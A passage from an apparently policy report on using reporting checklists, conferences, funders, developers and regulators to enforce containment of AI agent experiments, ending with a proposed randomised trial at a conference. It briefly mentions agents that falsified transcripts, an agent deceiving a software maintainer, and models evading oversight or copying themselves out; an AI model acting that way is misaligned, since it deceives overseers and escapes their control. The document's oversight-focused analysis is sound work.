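In the study of the Nature journals, a paper complied if it reported whether the researchers had taken a precaution. This is the right test for a reporting guideline, but it means that much of the improvement came from authors reporting that they had not taken one. After the policy began, 63% of papers on live animals reported whether the researchers had been blinded, but only 23% reported that they had been. For sample size calculations, 64% reported whether one had been done, and 15% reported having done one.

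These lower figures had also risen, from 4% for blinding and 2% for sample size calculations. Some researchers may have started taking these precautions because they knew they would have to answer a question about them, while others may have already been taking them and only started to report it. Published papers alone can't show which explanation is right, and none of the trials of checklists and reminders measured what happened in the laboratory.

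If agent researchers responded in the same way, many papers would admit that nobody had tested the network connection, and the agents would be no better contained. But a containment checklist might change behaviour more, because testing a connection is quick, whereas blinding an animal study can mean reorganising it. Many authors would probably rather run the test than admit they hadn't.

Researchers would have to know about a checklist question in time to act on it. Hair and colleagues mention the view that a checklist at submission comes too late, because how well researchers report their methods when applying for permission to experiment on animals correlates with how well they report them in the published paper. They suggest combining ARRIVE with PREPARE, a set of guidelines for planning animal experiments.

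### What went with improvement

The studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which features made a policy work. It helps to look at both the number of items in each policy and who, if anyone, checked the paper.

| Intervention | Items | Who compared the paper with the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals support ARRIVE (Leung and colleagues) | 20 | Unknown | No clear benefit |
| Journal requests a checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 38 subitems | Nobody at the journal | One subitem improved |
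| Nature journals require a checklist | 10 | Probably editors, to an unknown extent | Large gains on some items |
| Reviewers receive a reminder (Speich and colleagues) | 10 | Reviewers, if they chose to | No clear benefit |
| Authors receive specific requests (Blanco and colleagues, 2020) | 8 | A trained researcher | About 1.4 more items out of eight |

The two successful policies seem to have differed from the others because somebody at the journal followed up with authors about what they had reported. This follow-up is clear in the trial at *BMJ Open*. At the Nature journals it is an inference, because the study describes considerable work with authors to encourage them to complete the checklist but doesn't measure how much editors checked. Both policies also had short lists and reached authors during revision, when they were already changing the manuscript and wanted the journal to accept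 it. However, the reminders to reviewers also had short lists and made little difference, and WebCONSORT reached authors at the same stage without success.

Reporting of ethical approval fits this explanation. In the two journals that did not support ARRIVE, the share of papers with a full ethics statement rose from 36.8% in 2009 to 81.8% in 2015. Baker and colleagues credit editorial action for a similar change across animal research. *PLOS ONE* already checked for approval when it first screened a manuscript. An ethics statement is also short, and an editor can quickly see whether a paper includes one. A sentence giving the date and result of a connection test would be about as easy to check for, but the editor still wouldn't know whether the test was any good.

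## Who could enforce a standard in AI research

In medicine, a journal editor can hold back a trial report until its authors supply a missing detail. Editors have less power over agent research because much of it appears in preprints, system cards and blog posts. A containment standard would also need other enforcers, each of whom reaches different researchers.

| Enforcer | What it could require | What it could refuse | Whom it misses |
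|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | A checklist that someone compares with the paper | Acceptance | Authors who never submit |
| Preprint servers | A containment statement at upload | Posting | Companies that publish on their own sites |
| Funders | A containment plan before work starts | The grant, or later payments | Companies that pay for their own research |
| University review boards | Approval before the first run | Permission to start | Companies; at present, most studies without human participants |
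| Benchmark hosts | Settings and logs with each score | A place on the leaderboard | Custom experiments; scores that authors publish elsewhere |
| Evaluation vendors | A tested environment, by contract | Running the evaluation | Experiments that developers run themselves |
| Developers | Internal approval; conditions on special access to their models | Publication, or the access | Other developers; users of models with downloadable weights |
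| Governments | Reports, audits and minimum controls | In some cases, access to a market | Usually universities and small companies |

Few of them use these powers for containment so far. Conferences have the longest record of using checklists for other purposes.

### What the NeurIPS checklist changed

In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme that combined a code-sharing policy, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. Authors had to complete the checklist at submission and again for the final version, but they could answer "no" or "not applicable" to any question.

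The share of final NeurIPS papers that came with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, although the conference only "expected" code and did not require it. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to share code.

The checklist's own effect is less clear. Pineau and colleagues, who included organisers of the programme, had no conclusive evidence that the checklist had improved the quality of papers. Among reviewers, 34% found the answers useful for judging the paper. When authors said they had provided code, at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of the submissions.

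A much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), has since looked for an effect from checklists. It used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the rise began years before the checklists. The study also tracked seven kinds of detail at each conference, 35 trends in all, and tested whether each increased faster after the conference introduced a checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement. Fifteen of the trends were steeper afterwards, slightly fewer than chance would produce.

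This test could miss the benefit of a checklist that raised reporting once and then held it steady, because the trend would not get steeper. ICML also had only two years of papers after its checklist began. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist longest, five of the seven trends were steeper, compared with ten of 28 elsewhere. But five or more out of seven would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

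Descriptions of hardware were the exception, increasing faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the rate of increase rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Authors can look up hardware details after the experiment, as they can the details of animal husbandry in the *PLOS ONE* trial.

### Public answers at the ACL conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology, including EMNLP. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported eight of ten items more often than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. However, the later figures are self-reported, so some of the increase may come from authors ticking "yes" too readily. The answers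 hardly changed over the following year.

Papers with more "yes" answers on the form were more likely to be accepted, but those that answered "yes" to everything were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors had simply clicked through the form. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of the papers that answered "no" both to sharing the new data they had collected and to describing how they collected it.

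The current form, ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research Checklist* (2024), also covers ethics and effects on society. It told authors that failing to answer yes to a question was not grounds for rejection. But a misleading answer can lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). These rules would suit a containment checklist well, because authors could safely admit that nobody had tested the network but would risk rejection if they falsely claimed that somebody had.

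Since EMNLP 2025, the conferences have published each accepted paper's form, as Magnusson and colleagues had recommended. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 of these forms, with 73,922 answers. In the main track, about 45% of the explanations for answering "no" were empty or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude measure, since "we collected no data" is a perfectly good explanation in four words. Contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. On 281 of 1,809 main-track forms (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to one that depended on it. (The abstract gives 6%, which doesn't match this count.)

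Even a "yes" could be hard to check. Some authors said they had discussed potential risks in their limitations section, but that section covered only technical shortcomings. Publishing the forms evidently did not make all authors careful, and it is unclear whether it made them more careful, because nobody has compared these forms with earlier, unpublished ones.

The design of a containment form could avoid some of these problems. Software could disable follow-up questions that don't apply, as Jinnath and Zhao suggest. The form could also ask for a fact, such as the date of the connection test, instead of a tick that would reveal little.

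### What venues asked for in 2026

The NeurIPS Main Track Handbook (2026) requires every author to complete the paper checklist. The NeurIPS code of ethics has a section on harm caused by the research process, but it covers only human participants and data. The participant rules extend to interactions "between a technical system and human participants", but they call for fair pay and approval under the institution's procedures. They are therefore written for contact that researchers planned, and do not seem to cover a case where an agent tries to deceive a software maintainer without the researchers having planned it. The sections on safety and security mostly concern what might happen when people use the finished technology.

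At NeurIPS, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the ethics reviewers can comment but not reject. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, and NeurIPS reserves this for extreme cases. It can also revoke a paper's publication status later if the authors violated its code of ethics. NeurIPS could hardly use these powers against poor containment unless the code specified what authors had to do or disclose.

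Many agent benchmarks would appear in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track. Its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) make code mandatory when a paper's main contribution is executable, such as an evaluation toolkit. They also warn reviewers that submitted code may be unsafe, and recommend running it in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud machine cut off from the network. The guidelines include no question for authors about how they contained their agents. Adding one would be easy, and reviewers could compare the answer with the code they already receive.

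No major venue seems to have added a containment question since the incidents of July 2026. NeurIPS had set its 2026 rules before then. ICLR's 2027 deadline fell in September, but its author guidelines had no containment question as of 29 July. The guidelines require a statement on the authors' own use of AI and recommend statements on ethics and reproducibility. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose using AI to design experiments or interpret results. An author might therefore have to disclose that a model suggested an experiment, but not that the agents in the experiment had open internet access.

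Computer-security conferences have come closer. USENIX Security's 2026 call required every paper to include an ethics analysis based on the people the research might affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Such an analysis ought to include the owners of any system an agent might reach. But USENIX's preliminary call for 2027 only recommends an ethics appendix, though it still requires one on open science.

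The 2026 conference also had an unusually strict check on research materials. USENIX accepted papers only if a committee verified that their code and data were available, or if the authors explained why they had left something out. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who don't comply lose their place even after conditional acceptance. The same committee could check a containment record, which would provide the follow-up that the more successful medical interventions had. However, it is easier to verify that materials are available than that a sandbox worked.

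### Enforcers who act before publication

Preprint servers receive many papers that never reach a conference, and they can tighten their rules. In late 2025, for example, the computer-science section of arXiv, the main server for AI research, stopped accepting survey and position papers that had not passed peer review. A server could add a required field for network access and show the answer beside the abstract. Moderators could check whether the field was blank, but they would rarely have time to judge whether the answer was true, and the experiment would already be over.

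Funders can set requirements before researchers collect any data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes that they require researchers to register behavioural experiments on agents in advance, as health funders do for clinical trials. Researchers would publicly commit to the exact models, prompts and analysis, and disclose how many versions they had already tried. Vaccaro argues that rerunning an agent costs so little that researchers can keep changing the setup until they get the result they want. In a simulation, 2,430 versions of one experiment tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

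A containment plan would fit well in such a registration. Researchers would have to describe the network rules and the stop rule while there was still time to change them, and a funder could withhold money until they had tested both. Researchers could still run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest people can lie but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Sandbox logs would help detect late registration because they show when the first run started.

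University review boards could also stop a study before it starts, but their job is to protect human participants. An experiment in which an agent repairs software has no participants, so most boards would never see it, even if the agent could email anyone. Biosafety committees may be a better model. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health funding for certain genetic research must have a committee that reviews the work and sets the level of physical containment. A university could create a similar committee for agents with open internet access or with safeguards switched off. To avoid burdening other researchers, it could exempt agents that have passed a connection test and hold no real credentials.

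Benchmark hosts have more technical control because they can build the limits into the software. A host could ship a configuration that blocks the network, run the connection test automatically and include the result with every score. Teams that changed the configuration could still compete, but the leaderboard would mark their results. The public logs behind the SWE-bench leaderboard show that a host can collect this sort of evidence. But hosts have no power over researchers who use the benchmark and publish the score themselves.

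When a developer hires an evaluation vendor, either company can insist on conditions. A contract could require both to sign a record of the connection test before the first run, which might have prevented the failures in Irregular's exercises. But the developer pays the vendor, so the vendor may hesitate to delay a test shortly before a model's release.

Developers can enforce a standard on their own staff faster than anyone else. They see the experiment before it runs, hold the logs and decide what goes into the system card. A company could refuse to publish any agent result without a containment statement from someone outside the team. It could also refuse computing time for the experiment, which would matter more when nobody intends to publish the result.

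Developers also have some power over outside researchers. UK AISI needed developers' cooperation to test models without the usual hacking classifiers, and a developer could require a containment plan in return for such access. This would cover many of the riskiest studies, including those at universities, but not studies of models whose weights anyone can download. However, developers would be writing rules that can embarrass them, and they could relax those rules when a release was late.

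### What regulators see and what the public sees

Governments can compel developers to report, but existing rules focus on the most powerful models and on severe risks, so they address containment only indirectly.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, describing their evaluations, results and safeguards, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests. The code also lists sandboxes among the security measures that stop a model from copying itself out of the company. But it doesn't seem to require a separate account of the sandbox, permissions and monitoring for each test, so a company could describe its evaluations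 in detail without saying whether anyone had checked the network.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law has no requirement specific to test environments. It forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception might cover a developer that wrongly reported its sandbox was offline but honestly believed it.

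| Rule | What the regulator receives | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The full model report; reports of serious incidents | A summary, where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | The framework and release reports, with redactions; from 2027, an anonymised annual summary of incidents |

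The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in immediate danger. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack on Hugging Face. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that falsified transcripts met that definition. The EU code's reporting duty is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days, but it is less clear how the code applies to a model that exists only for testing.

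The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but they would not cover universities. The standards could do more for containment than any checklist if they included connection tests and live monitoring, but it is not yet clear what they will require or whether the auditors' findings will be public.

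A report to a regulator serves a different purpose from a public one. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting, which goes one way to an authority after the event, from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know. It also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. A regulator can see details that would be unsafe to publish, and can penalise a company that hides them. But OpenAI's public notice led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, Anthropic would have depended on that regulator to pass on the warning. Developers could send the sensitive details to the regulator and publish the cause of the failure at the same time.

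### A trial at a conference

Nobody has yet tested whether a containment checklist changes what authors report. A large conference could test this because it receives thousands of papers at once. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an independent review board.

ICLR's timetable would suit such a trial particularly well. Authors register an abstract five days before the paper is due, they can revise the paper after seeing the reviews, and the conference eventually makes rejected papers public too. The trial might work like this:

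1. When they register, all authors answer a neutral question about whether their study lets a language model use tools.
2. A computer randomly assigns the papers that qualify to the usual process or to the containment checklist.
3. A trained checker compares each paper in the checklist group with its form, and sends the authors specific requests along with the reviews.
4. After the deadline for revisions, two raters independently score every paper in both groups, and a third settles disagreements. They don't see the forms, the requests or the group.
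5. The main result is the share of papers that state what the agent could reach and how the authors checked.

The third step matters because the medical trials give little reason to expect much from a form alone. The raters should score only the paper, since counting facts found just on the form would give the checklist group an unfair advantage. They would also need a copy without any phrase that reveals the group, such as "see our containment checklist". To preserve the random assignment, they should score rejected papers as well, because the checklist might affect which papers are accepted.

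The number of papers depends on how large an improvement the organisers want to be able to detect. Suppose 50% of papers would report the main result without the checklist and 65% with it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the number in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

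where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. Before rounding, the first term is about 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15², or about 167 papers per group and 334 in total.

ACL (2026) reports more than 12,148 submissions to its main conference that year. If 3% of them described agents with tools, about 364 would qualify, just enough for the trial. If the raters scored only accepted papers, the trial would need about 910 qualifying submissions, because ACL accepts roughly 37% of submissions.

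The 50% starting point is a guess, and other assumptions change the answer considerably.

| Without the checklist | With the checklist | Papers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 167 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 53%, because the checklist influenced some of the comparison group | 65% | 260 |

The last row shows the effect of contamination, which occurs when authors in the comparison group learn what is on the checklist. ICLR lets one person be an author on up to 20 papers, so someone who receives the checklist for one paper may use it to improve another in the comparison group. If a fifth of the comparison papers changed as much as the checklist papers did, the difference would shrink from 15 points to 12, and the trial would need over 50% more papers.

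The organisers could reduce contamination by putting all papers from the same laboratory in the same group. But those papers would tend to be similar, so each would add less information. With three papers per laboratory and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the sample would have to grow by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 234 papers per group. Some information would still pass between the groups through collaborations between laboratories. The conference would also have to keep the forms private until the revision deadline and tell authors about the experiment without revealing the questions.

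Reviewers who saw the checklist on one paper could also spread its questions by asking them about the next, so only the trained checkers should see it. Keeping it from reviewers would spare them extra work as well. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers looked at the code in only about 43% of the reviews that noted it was available, and ICLR has since limited submissions because their growth was straining the review system.

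The main burden would be the checkers' time. Checking eight CONSORT items took 87 minutes a paper at *BMJ Open*, and at that rate 167 papers would take about 242 hours. A shorter core list of containment items might take less. A language model could do the first pass, but the organisers would need an exception to the rules at some venues. NeurIPS, for example, bans reviewers in its evaluations track from using language models at all.

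The trial's organisers could also check authors' conduct by asking a random sample in both groups for the dated output of any connection test. They would probably find few tests from before the first run, because authors would receive the checklist only days before the deadline. A second trial could send the checklist months earlier, through a funder or a benchmark host, and compare how many research teams tested their sandboxes before starting.
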